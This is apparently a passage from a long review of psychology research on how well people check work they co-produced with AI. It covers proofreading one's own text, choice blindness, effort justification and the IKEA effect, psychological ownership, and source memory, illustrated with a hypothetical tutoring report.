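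In a second experiment, Daneman and Stainton had students wait two weeks before proofreading. The deficit disappeared, and students proofread their own essays as accurately as a stranger's essay that they had read beforehand. The students presumably still knew they had written the essays and may still have been proud of them, so if pride had caused the misses, it should have continued to do so. Memory for exact wording, however, fades. Daneman and Stainton concluded that the problem was extreme familiarity and had little to do with authorship as such.

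That seems the most likely interpretation, but other things besides memory change over two weeks. The students in the first experiment had just spent half an hour writing on the same subject and may have been bored with it.

### Two eye-tracking experiments that did not find the effect

For nearly three decades, hardly anyone tested this explanation rigorously. Burgoyne did so with an eye tracker, which records where a reader looks and for how long. People who fill in a text from memory should rest their eyes on fewer words, make longer jumps between them and spend less time on each than people who read from the page.

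Burgoyne's first experiment found no sign that students were worse at proofreading their own essays. One possible reason was that they were familiar with the essays but not overfamiliar, which would do no harm on Daneman and Stainton's account. In the second experiment, Burgoyne had students study their own essays before proofreading to make them overfamiliar. This time there was a difference in the predicted direction, but it was weak and not statistically significant.

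A small real effect would often produce a result like that, and so would noise alone. The result is harder to reconcile with a 20% deficit, especially as the second experiment was designed to create the conditions for one. Together, the 1993 and 2019 studies suggest only that, soon after writing, people may overlook slips in their own text that they would have caught in someone else's. Any such effect is small or fragile enough that two deliberate attempts failed to establish it. The common advice that nobody can proofread their own writing is much stronger than this evidence supports.

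Other factors predicted success more reliably in Burgoyne's experiments. Students missed wrong words more often than misspellings, and errors in small grammatical words more often than errors in nouns and verbs. Those who spent longer on the task and looked at more of the text found more errors. Careful people may also be slow readers, though, so telling someone to slow down might not have the same effect. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, predicted performance, while reading comprehension and working memory did not.

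Some evidence even suggests that authors have an advantage. In an experiment where a computer program altered small grammatical words, people's familiarity with their own passages seemed to help them notice the changes. This is plausible, since a wrong word that someone else has put into your sentence can look out of place.

This line of research has a limitation. The experiments test whether people notice errors that researchers planted in their writing, which is different from noticing mistakes they made themselves. A writer who believes that "accommodate" has one "m" will miss that misspelling even when rereading with fresh eyes.

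Damage does happen in co-produced work, for instance when a model polishes a paragraph and changes "some pupils" to "most pupils". The proofreading experiments are a reasonable guide to errors like this, but a poor guide to the deletion in the tutoring script, because the researcher had seen and accepted that decision.

### Using choice blindness to disguise a person's own argument

To measure leniency, an experimenter needs people to judge their own reasoning without knowing that it is theirs. The usual method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people don't notice that someone has swapped their earlier choice for another, and then defend the new one.

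Johansson and colleagues first demonstrated choice blindness in 2005 with photographs. Participants looked at pairs of women's faces, picked the more attractive one, and then explained their choice with the photograph in front of them. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Hall and colleagues later used sleight of hand to reverse some of people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and many people argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said.

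In those experiments, people mistook a choice they hadn't made for their own. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) also reports the reverse, in which people mistook their own argument for a stranger's. In the first of two experiments, 237 people recruited online worked through five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise. A problem of this kind might say that none of the apples in a shop are organic, and ask what follows about the fruit there. The answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic, which depends on the unstated premise that apples are fruit. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote a reason for their choice.

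Participants then saw the problems again. Each came with a reminder of their own answer, along with a different answer and an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer if the argument persuaded them. On four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the argument. On the remaining problem, the answer and argument attributed to another participant were the person's own, and the reminder was false. It showed the correct answer to people who had been wrong and a common wrong answer to people who had been right.

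Among participants who didn't notice that the argument they were judging was their own, 56% rejected it. They were fairly discerning, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. A second experiment, with 174 people, gave very similar results. Participants rejected 58% of their own arguments, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

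The second experiment also measured how critical people were while writing the arguments. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a reason for it and could revise the answer while writing. The table shows how often people who missed the trick abandoned right and wrong answers on the swapped problem.

| Stage | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
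| Writing their own argument | 20% | 24% |
| Judging it later as a stranger's | 69% | 43% |

If a wrong answer counts as an error, the left column is the detection rate and the right column is the false alarm rate. While writing, people could not tell their good answers from their bad ones. The 20% includes people who switched from one wrong answer to another. When people thought the argument was a stranger's, both rates rose, but detection rose much more. The average score was 2.9 out of five both for the quick answers and after people had written their reasons, so seeing the problems a second time doesn't explain the improvement.

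### The participants who noticed, and the false reminder

The main weakness of these experiments is that when the researchers described the trick at the end, about half of the participants said they had noticed it (53% in the first experiment and 46% in the second). The researchers excluded these people from the main results. This was cautious, because only 32% of them in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which problem had been altered, so some had probably noticed nothing.

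Excluding this many people could still distort the results, because those who had answered correctly were more likely to notice (64% against 41% in the first experiment, and 61% against 30% in the second). The remaining group therefore had a higher share of wrong answers than the full sample, and people reject arguments for wrong answers more often. This distortion seems small, since weighting the rejection rates by the share of all participants who had answered correctly lowers the 56% to about 53% and the 58% to about 54%.

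But this assumes that the people who noticed would otherwise have behaved like those who did not, and there is no way to check that. Those who noticed may have thought harder about the problem or cared more about the answer. A researcher who has spent days on a study is probably more like them and would recognize their own reasoning immediately.

The remaining participants may also not have been completely fooled. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) swapped the answers people in Argentina had given to political statements, and found that people were less confident in the swapped answers even when they hadn't noticed the swap. If Trouche and colleagues' participants were similarly less confident in the answer on the reminder, they should have been more willing to drop it and accept the "stranger's" argument. That would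 have lowered the rejection rate, so the true effect could be somewhat larger than measured.

The false reminder is a more serious problem for applying the result to oversight, because it changed two things at once. Participants thought that someone else had written the argument and that their own answer was different. The disagreement alone may have made them more critical.

Trouche and colleagues favour this explanation. They point to older research in which people examined arguments only superficially when they agreed with the conclusion, even when the arguments were someone else's. People would then be lenient with their own arguments mainly because they already agree with the conclusions. The reminder also showed the correct answer to everyone who had been wrong, a hint that real reviewers don't get. Some participants may have recognized that answer as correct without weighing their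 old argument.

If authorship makes people lenient, handing the tutoring study's report to a colleague should help. If agreement with the conclusion does, a colleague who badly wants the programme to have worked may be no better at finding errors than the researcher, and a researcher who has come to doubt the result may be as good at it as any outsider. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, but they do show that people can find flaws in arguments they were satisfied with a few minutes earlier, so those participants had the ability to see the flaws all along.

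### A typed sentence, a requested one and an accepted one

Writing with an AI seems likely to make people less overfamiliar with the text but no less lenient toward it. The model wrote much of the text, so the person can't recite it from memory. But they may have adopted the model's arguments, and may judge them as leniently as their own. How familiar and how lenient the person is depends on how a given sentence got into the document, as three sentences from the tutoring report illustrate.

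The researcher typed the first one, in the introduction: "Every pupil took a mathematics test in autumn and again in spring." If they had mistyped "spring" as "sprig", they would be least likely to notice it that same afternoon, if Daneman and Stainton are right. The sentence is false, because 90 tutored pupils had left before the spring test. The researcher wrote it from the study plan, in which every pupil took both tests, and may miss the error by rereading the sentence with that plan in mind. This explanation extends the proofreading result from errors in words to errors of fact, which the essay experiments did not test.

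Suppose the researcher then asked the model to make clear that the study had not invented any data, and the model wrote: "The analysis uses recorded test scores only, with no estimated values." The sentence is true. The fault lies in how the policy it describes affected the sample, and the researcher already agreed with that policy because it was their own idea. The wording is new to them, so they should notice a slip in it about as easily as in a stranger's text, but it gives them no reason to question the policy. Of the three cases, this is probably the one where a co-producer's check is least useful.

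The researcher accepted the third sentence from the model's draft of the results: "Tutored pupils gained six points more than pupils in the comparison group." They wrote none of it and didn't ask for that conclusion, so neither mechanism straightforwardly applies. The sentence is closer to the stranger's arguments that Trouche and colleagues' participants examined critically. But those participants believed they held a different answer, while the researcher was hoping for this one.

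Someone who accepts an AI's suggestion may not have formed a view of their own to compare it with. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which combines interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions of writing with AI, found that writers often began weighing the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then elaborated on those suggestions. They did not notice the AI's influence, and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Such writers may come to treat accepted sentences as their own, though the study did not measure whether they judged them more leniently. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people also misremember what they wrote with AI and what they wrote without it, so by the final check they may not be able to tell which sentences came from the AI.

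In the proofreading experiments where familiarity helped people find errors, they had first read a clean copy and could compare the damaged text with it. This suggests that familiarity may help co-producers less, because they often have no clean copy in mind. The deletion was already in the first simplified script the researcher saw, and every rereading since then has made the faulty version more familiar.

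When the model revises something the person wrote, however, the person remembers the original. Co-producers might therefore be quite good at noticing an error the model introduces into their own paragraph, but poor at noticing one in the model's first draft.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how well co-producers and independent reviewers catch errors planted in AI-assisted work. The predictions about the three sentences are extrapolated from research on students' essays and logic puzzles, and they could be wrong about the size of the difference or even its direction.

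The closest study is probably the one by Röttger and colleagues, in which strangers read political paragraphs that the writers had approved. Some writers had a large change to notice. AI assistance raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded least confident (the 10th percentile), compared with 2.6 points at the 90th percentile. But the paragraphs contained no planted errors, so the study can't show whether the readers would have caught mistakes that the writers missed.

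Studies that test whether reviewers catch known errors have used people who did not help produce the work. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* checked values that they had not helped to extract. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and randomly labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI. This design can show whether experts treat an AI's mistakes differently from a person's, but the experts had not helped to produce the score.

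Planting errors in research reports is feasible. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and commercial AI review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. In each of the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The study did not measure false alarms, but a comparison of human reviewers would need to.

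An experiment could have people write a short report with an AI model while software records which sentences they typed, requested or merely accepted. The experimenters would then plant errors in all three kinds of sentence. Half the participants would check their own report and half would check someone else's, and both groups would have the same amount of time. To separate the effect of authorship from the effect of agreement, the experimenters could give some outside reviewers a report whose conclusion they already believed. The experimenters would also need to count the errors that arose during the writing, because an author may find a planted error unusually easy to spot.

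The planted errors should include omissions, since the tutoring report's most damaging fault is that it never mentions the 90 pupils who left. It is hard to guess whether authors or outsiders would catch more omissions. An author may remember the missing fact and not notice that the report leaves it out, while an outsider, who has only the report to go on, may never think to ask about it.

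## Effort, ownership and the valuation of one's own work

The tutoring researcher had put days of work into the report by the time they reread the finished version. People tend to think better of something they have worked hard for, a tendency psychologists call effort justification. A co-producer who overrates the work for this reason might let errors through. Experiments support the idea that effort makes people overrate what they made, sometimes even when they made it with generative AI. None of these experiments tested whether the same people miss more errors.

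### An initiation for a dull discussion group

Members of clubs with harsh initiations may like their clubs more just because only keen people put up with the initiation. To rule this out, Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, randomly assigned 63 college women to three conditions. All had volunteered for a discussion group on the psychology of sex. A third joined straight away, a third first had to read five mildly sexual words aloud to the experimenter, and the rest first had to read aloud 12 obscene words and two vivid descriptions of sex from novels.

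All of them then listened on headphones to what they believed was the group's live discussion. It was a recording about sexual behaviour in lower animals, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The speakers mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales. Their total ratings averaged 195 after the severe initiation, 171 after the mild one and 167 with no initiation.

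Aronson and Mills explained this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel pressure to change one of two beliefs that clash. A woman who had just embarrassed herself to join a boring group could decide that the embarrassment wasn't so bad or that the group wasn't so boring. After the severe initiation the embarrassment was hard to deny, so she thought better of the group. The mild initiation left little to justify and made no appreciable difference to how women saw the group. On this account, typing one short request to a model shouldn't make anyone overrate the answer.

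Pay may matter too. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 people and rewarded about half of them for completing the initiation. The effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people had received the reward. Most co-producers are paid, which gives them another way to justify the effort, so results from unpaid volunteers may not fully apply to them.

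### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

The women in the 1959 study had suffered for the discussion but had no part in making it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, studied things people had made themselves. In their first experiment, with 52 participants, some assembled a plain black IKEA storage box and others inspected an identical, pre-assembled one. Everyone then bid on the box. The experimenters would draw a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much would buy the box at the drawn price, so people did best by bidding what it was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. Nobody could customize the box, so the builders weren't bidding more because theirs suited them better.

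A second experiment compared makers with outsiders. People folded origami frogs and cranes and bid an average of 23 cents for their own. Other people bid 5 cents for the same creations and 27 cents for ones made by experienced folders. Another 14 students folded cranes, bid an average of 19 cents for them, and guessed that a typical student would bid 21. Since they expected others to value the cranes about as highly as they did, this suggests they overestimated the cranes' quality and weren't merely fond of them. That would be a bigger problem in a reviewer, because someone who is merely fond of their work can still see its flaws.

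The effect seems to depend on finishing the product. People who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's set. Those who built a set and then took it apart bid 43 cents for their own and 29 cents for their partner's, a difference that could easily be chance, even though they had handled the pieces for longest. In the last experiment, with 39 people, those who completed an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, while those stopped two steps before the end bid 59 cents. The unfinished box came with all its parts and would have taken little effort to complete, but it was still a slightly worse product, which may explain part of the gap.

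If completion matters in the same way for reports, the tutoring researcher would have overrated the study most at the final check, when their judgement mattered most, and been less attached to it when the first simplified script arrived. Working with a model may reduce this difference, though, because each round of prompting can return something that already looks finished. Norton and colleagues also suggest that when many people contribute to a project, such as open-source software, each may feel less attached to it. Nobody knows whether working with an AI has the same effect.

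### The IKEA effect with generative AI

*The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024) found that people valued images they created with AI more when they had put more effort into creating them. In the study, 174 people in Germany created images with either a high or a low level of effort. It wasn't obvious that effort would have the same effect as it does when people assemble a box, because they can see what their work added to the box but can't easily tell how their prompts shaped an image.

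Nemeth and Czuprak (2025), in *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration*, found a similar result for text in a randomized trial. People who had worked with ChatGPT to produce a text preferred the result and would have paid more for it. Earlier studies had looked for the IKEA effect in AI-generated text and did not find it. Nemeth and Czuprak say they refuted those studies by combining all the conditions known to trigger the effect. Their trial shows that the effect can occur with text, but if it requires all of those conditions at once, it may be uncommon in ordinary work. The earlier studies may then be a fair guide to what happens when some of the conditions are missing.

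Another, simpler explanation for the higher price is that a person who steers a model can get a text that suits them better, and it's reasonable to pay more for that. Norton and colleagues avoided this problem by using a standard box. With AI, an experimenter would have to show that people overvalue a text compared with an outside standard, such as the judgment of independent readers with similar tastes.

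Nemeth and Czuprak's participants also became more satisfied with ChatGPT and were willing to pay more for it. If effort raises people's opinion of the tool as well as the product, a co-producer might question the model's next answer less after a long and successful session. That would add to automation bias, but the trial did not test whether this happens.

### AI help usually weakens the sense of ownership

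Other research seems to point the opposite way. AI help tends to reduce psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, whoever legally owns it. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked participants to produce stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Participants wrote one story alone and prompted GPT-3.5 for the others, with a required prompt length for each. They rated their ownership of each story from 1 to 7.

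| How people produced the story | First experiment (31 people) | Second experiment (34 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | | 4.70 |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | | 4.54 |
| Wrote it alone | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Longer prompts restored a good part of the lost sense of ownership, but the gain stopped once the prompt was about as long as the story. The length of the prompt probably mattered less than how much it shaped the story. In the first experiment, people felt more ownership when the story was more similar to their prompt and when they reported more effort. In the second, the extra words didn't make the stories more similar to the prompts, and ownership didn't increase. Participants could submit only one prompt per story and couldn't edit the result, so someone who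 directs a model over many rounds might feel more ownership than these scores suggest.

Felt ownership also drops in other tasks. In an experiment with 136 people, *Support Or Substitution* reports that ChatGPT improved problem-solving but reduced people's sense of ownership of the result. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write three texts in varying order: an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with sentence-by-sentence AI suggestions. Ownership was 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale for the two assisted texts, although some of that difference may reflect how people feel about emails and cover letters.

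Lower effort may also make work feel less meaningful. In an experiment in Mehler's (2025) dissertation, *Influencing Factors on the Adoption of AI*, 161 experienced programmers did coding or debugging tasks with and without ChatGPT. Those who coded found the task less meaningful with ChatGPT's help. In both kinds of task, people who felt they had put in less effort also tended to find the work less meaningful.

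*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a general IKEA effect for AI work. In three studies, 651 regular AI users each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In the second study, 250 people in Britain rated the quality of their AI-assisted work at 4.92 out of 7 and their solo work at 5.38. They also thought the AI-assisted work was less creative and would sell for less.

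Participants said they had put much less effort into the AI-assisted work than into the work they did without AI (3.86 against 5.39). When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in rated quality disappeared. The difference in price reversed, so that for the same reported effort, people thought the AI-assisted work was worth more. Carson and colleagues argue that effort justification can't explain their main finding, that people feel less authentic and less connected to work made with AI. That seems right, since those differences remained after the adjustment. But quality and price are closer to what a reviewer has to judge, and lower effort may explain why people rated their AI-assisted work worse on those measures.

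The study has weaknesses as a test of this. Participants chose which works to recall, and 59 chose a craft or hobby project as their solo work, while only 25 chose one as their AI-assisted work. Some participants also felt guilty about using AI, and may have rated the result lower for that reason, whatever its quality.

### How both findings can be true

Mehler and colleagues compared people who put more or less effort into working with AI, whereas Carson and colleagues compared work made with AI to work made without it. AI could reduce the average effort people put in, and so the value they place on the result, while people who work hard with it still value the result more than those who don't.

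This fits the survey by Wei and colleagues, in which people felt that work was theirs when they had led or reworked it. Some respondents said the model's failures had helped, because a bad draft showed them what they didn't want and rejecting it made the final version feel more like theirs. These respondents may have felt ownership because they had found faults, whereas the worry is that ownership keeps people from seeing faults. The tasks that respondents didn't feel were theirs were often chores, such as routine emails, so they may have lacked interest in those tasks before they used AI.

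But ownership doesn't always follow how much a person contributed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, half the participants got suggestions in a style based on a sample of their own writing. This restored 0.43 points of ownership, even though it also raised the share of suggested text in their drafts by about five percentage points. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports that people found developing ideas more work in human-led modes than in model-led ones. Yet those in the model-led mode with only a single exchange put the AI's share of the creative thinking at about 40 on a scale from 0 (mostly the human) to 100 (mostly the AI), almost the same as people in one of the human-led modes.

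### Why approvers and directors might miss different errors

Someone who accepts a report after one request has little effort to justify and probably doesn't feel that the report is theirs, so they have no special reason to overrate it. The danger is that they won't care enough to read it closely, or won't understand it. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents expected to be annoyed if they ever had to fix the code they had produced with AI.

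An experiment in *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave when they think an AI has done the work. In the experiment, 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands judged three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half believed an AI had written them and half believed a human professional had. At the end, participants could offer a slogan of their own. People in the AI group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to do so, a drop of about 13%, and they found the task very slightly less meaningful.

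They also thought the slogans were worse and trusted their source less, so a low opinion of the AI's work did not lead them to try harder to improve on it. The effect came mainly from the Dutch participants, and writing a slogan is a different task from checking one. Nikolova and colleagues also cite a study by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people do more of a later reading task, so it is too early to say that AI work makes people lazy.

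Directors, by contrast, have put in effort, usually know the work well, and have reasons for much of what is in it. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index found that people who went back and forth with Claude also questioned it more. Directors may therefore catch plenty of errors along the way but still approve those that follow from their own choices, as the tutoring researcher did with the deletion. In joint drafting, the same person may skim the model's paragraphs and judge their own too leniently.

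Detection and false alarm rates alone wouldn't distinguish skimming from making excuses, because people who do either will flag very little. A better test would be to point to the missed error and ask the person about it. An approver who understands the subject should immediately agree that it's wrong, whereas a director might defend it.

### Does valuing the work more mean missing more errors?

The experiments measured bids, liking and feelings of ownership, but didn't test whether people who overrate their work miss more of its faults. Norton and colleagues never asked the origami makers to find the bad folds, and a maker could have listed every one and still wanted to keep the frog. Similarly, a person could be proud of a report's research design and still check its arithmetic ruthlessly.

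Aronson and Mills (1959) came closest to testing whether effort makes people worse at noticing faults, though they didn't intend to. Their recorded discussion was full of deliberate faults, such as speakers contradicting themselves, and women who had gone through a severe initiation rated it higher than the other women did. They may have noticed fewer contradictions, or noticed just as many and minded them less. Asking the women to count the contradictions would have given a detection rate.

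Ownership could also make people more careful. Joshi and Vogel note that it can increase a sense of responsibility. Someone whose name is on a report has more to lose from a mistake in it than someone passing on a chatbot's answer. The same feeling could make a person look harder for errors but be more reluctant to admit the ones they find. These effects could cancel out, in which case an experiment that measured only their combined effect would find no effect of ownership.

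Motivation changes how people edit. In two experiments reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 600 people wrote short stories or product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. Some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among those with the assistant, the people rewarded for originality kept less of the AI's text word for word, though they still used the assistant. The texts written for originality also scored somewhat lower on technical quality. The extra editing brought the texts closer to the originality that the bonus rewarded, but that bonus did not reward accuracy.

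Ownership might direct people's attention in a similar way. In Wei and colleagues' survey, a common reason for disowning a piece of writing was that it didn't sound like the writer. A writer who cares about this will rewrite sentences that don't sound like them but may leave a bad analysis alone.

### An experiment that would connect them

A useful experiment would vary how much effort people put in while keeping the finished work the same. Participants could produce a short data report with a model. One group would make a single request. Another would steer the model through six rounds, answering questions and correcting drafts. The software would bring both groups to the same final report, with the same planted errors. A third group would make no decisions but read a record of someone else's six rounds, so they would know the history without having done the work.

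Everyone would then check the report, and the experimenters would count the errors found and the correct passages wrongly flagged. Those who did the steering should find fewer errors than those who only read the record if effort makes people lenient, and more if ownership makes them careful. Comparing the people who read the record with those who made a single request would show how much the background knowledge helps by itself. The experimenters could also show participants each error they had missed and ask whether they thought it was a mistake, to distinguish errors they overlooked from errors they excused.

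Some of the planted errors should result from participants' choices, and others should come from the model alone. Half of each group could check the report before the last section is written, to test whether a finished report is harder to criticize than an unfinished one.

The experimenters should ask people to rate the report before they check it for errors. Someone who has searched it and found nothing wrong has good reason to rate it highly, so high ratings taken after the check would correlate with missed errors even if effort and ownership affected neither.

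## Remembering who wrote what

A few weeks after signing off the tutoring report, the researcher gets an email asking how the study handled missing test scores, and replies, "I only used pupils with both scores." But the decision to leave out the other pupils came from the model's script. By then, the researcher may remember the decision well but wrongly think they made it.

Source memory is memory for where an idea or sentence came from. Psychologists distinguish it from item memory, which is memory for the idea or sentence itself. People who produce work with an AI need source memory to check the AI's contributions more carefully than their own.

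### How people work out where a memory came from

According to the source monitoring framework, the leading account of source memory, memories don't include a record of their origin. *Monitoring what is real* explains that people infer the origin from a memory's features, such as its sights and sounds, time and place, emotions, and traces of the thinking that went into it. Someone who remembers hearing a news story but can't picture it might conclude that it was on the radio. Memories of one's own ideas tend to contain more traces of thinking and less sensory detail than memories of outside events. When these features are faint, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar something feels or how easily it comes to mind.

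Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, note that people find it harder to remember where an item came from than to remember the item itself, and that they do worse at remembering the source when the possible sources are similar. A colleague's suggestion comes with a voice, a face and perhaps a meeting room to remember it by, whereas a model's suggestion appears on the same screen as the researcher's own sentences, about the same subject, and the researcher may then edit both.

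### Claiming other people's ideas

Psychologists have studied unknowing plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, since the 1980s. In the standard experiment, which Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989, people take turns producing ideas in a group and later try to recall only their own. They regularly include some that came from others. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) describes a version in which people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants. A review, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible explanation.

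People are especially likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups of four take turns suggesting unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. The students then wrote down improvements to some of the group's ideas, pictured others, and did nothing more with the rest. A week later, they tried to list only the ideas they had suggested themselves. Out of every 12 ideas from other students, they wrongly claimed about 1.4 of those they had improved, 0.5 of those they had pictured and 0.3 of those they had only heard.

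The effect was the same whether students had improved an idea for their own use or for an older person's, so it wasn't due to the ideas becoming more personal. Perfect and Stark argue that improving an idea takes the same sort of mental work as inventing one, and that people later confuse the two. In earlier experiments, they had found that improving an idea twice could make these false claims as much as 13 times more common, and that offering people money to avoid the mistake did not eliminate it.

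Even among the ideas they had improved, the students claimed only about one in nine as their own. But much of a conscientious person's work with a model is improving its suggestions, and a model can make many of them, so even a low rate could produce many mistaken claims.

### Source memory after working with a chatbot

For *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues gave 184 people in Britain and the United States eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants came up with five ideas of one to three words for each problem, alone for half the problems and with a chatbot for the other half. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting words.

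About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. The short ideas did not appear again. For each sentence, participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with its idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how confident they were in each answer. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first, so few would have had a reason to keep notes.

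The table shows the study's estimates of how often people attributed the ideas and sentences correctly, and how much lower the odds of a correct answer were than when people worked alone throughout.

| Idea | Sentence | Idea attributed correctly | Drop in odds | Sentence attributed correctly | Drop in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | | 91.5% | |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 95% | 79.0% | 65% |
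| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 86% | 80.0% | 63% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | about 70% | 89.2% | about 24% |

People who had done everything alone attributed 92.4% of their ideas correctly, or about 12 right answers for every wrong one. When the idea came from the chatbot and people wrote the sentence themselves, they were right 37.7% of the time, or about 0.6 right answers for every wrong one. The odds of a correct answer, meaning this ratio of right to wrong answers, were therefore 95% lower, while accuracy was about 55 percentage points lower.

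When accuracy starts out high, a modest change can look large if it is expressed in odds. The 65% drop in odds for sentences is a fall in accuracy from 91.5% to 79.0%, so people still knew who had written most of them.

### Why mixed work was hardest to attribute

An accuracy of 37.7% means that people said about 62% of these ideas from the chatbot were their own. If they had merely forgotten the source and guessed, they would have been right about 50% of the time. Perfect and Stark's explanation fits this well. Writing a sentence about an idea takes thought, and a week later people could have mistaken the memory of that thought for the memory of having the idea.

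In the reverse case, where people had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, they credited AI with 36% of their own ideas. They were looking at the chatbot's sentence, which may have made the idea seem like the chatbot's too.

People may have done better on consistent work, where the same source supplied both the idea and the sentence, partly because the sources are easier to guess. Someone who remembers the source of one can assume the same for the other, which is right for consistent work but wrong for mixed work. However, people can't have relied entirely on this assumption. If they had always given the same answer for the idea as for the sentence, they would have correctly attributed only about 20% of the ideas in mixed work. They did better than that, especially with their own ideas.

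Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people who have to rely on memory should do a piece of work either entirely by themselves or with AI at every step. This would probably help with attribution, but people remembered the fully AI-assisted work itself less well. They failed to recognise about 12% of the sentences when they had used the chatbot for both steps, compared with about 2% when they had worked alone.

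Participants may also have correctly identified who wrote some sentences without remembering. More than half said that writing style had sometimes helped them decide. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that style explains much, because people in other studies could identify AI-generated text only 50–55% of the time. However, people may find it much easier to tell a chatbot's sentences from their own than from a stranger's.

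The scoring of ideas was also a little strict. Participants could have typed their own idea into the chat and pasted back the chatbot's wording of it. If they later called that idea their own, the study counted their answer as wrong, though many people would agree that the idea was theirs.

It is hard to know how well these results apply to a report that took days to write. The tutoring researcher cares about the study and made each decision for a reason, which should make the decisions easier to remember. But a report goes through many more rounds of revision than these one-sentence answers did, and a paragraph that the researcher and the model have each rewritten twice may be harder to attribute than anything in the experiment.

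### Confidence in wrong attributions

Participants didn't seem to notice how much worse they were at attributing mixed work. On a scale from 0 (very unsure) to 100 (very sure), their average confidence about the source of an idea was 85 when they had worked alone. It was 80 when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, although they were less than half as accurate. In that condition, more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

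At the end, participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These are relative figures, so someone who got 50% of the ideas right would typically have guessed 56%. The overestimates look mild because they cover all the material, including the work people had done alone and remembered well.

A co-producer who looks up the source of a passage only when unsure who wrote it would therefore miss many of the ideas they had wrongly claimed as their own, because they felt sure about those.

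### Credit for joint work

People can also misjudge their share of a piece of work soon after finishing it. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, had ten people plan a trip with a language model and rate their own and the model's contributions from 1 to 5. The participants then studied an analysis of their conversation that traced each requirement in the plan to the messages that had led to it. When they rated the contributions again, they scored their own share in carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on average and the model's share 0.5 points higher.

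Participants' ratings of their own part in setting the goals hardly changed on average, so they had mainly overstated how much of the execution was theirs. One said, "although I agree with the final outputs, I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study was very small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the on-screen scores may have swayed the second ratings.

Their analysis of 638 real conversations suggests why people might overlook these small decisions. Users did most of the goal-setting, but the models contributed more as the goals became more specific. In data analysis, the models eventually introduced more new requirements than the users did. The deletion in the tutoring script was one such decision, because the researcher set the goal and asked for something simple, but the model determined what "simple" meant.

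Sometimes a decision can't be clearly credited to either the person or the model. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had stated under the model's influence and found that 60% were responses to a draft or other model output. The tutoring researcher similarly asked for a simpler script only after seeing the model's first attempt.

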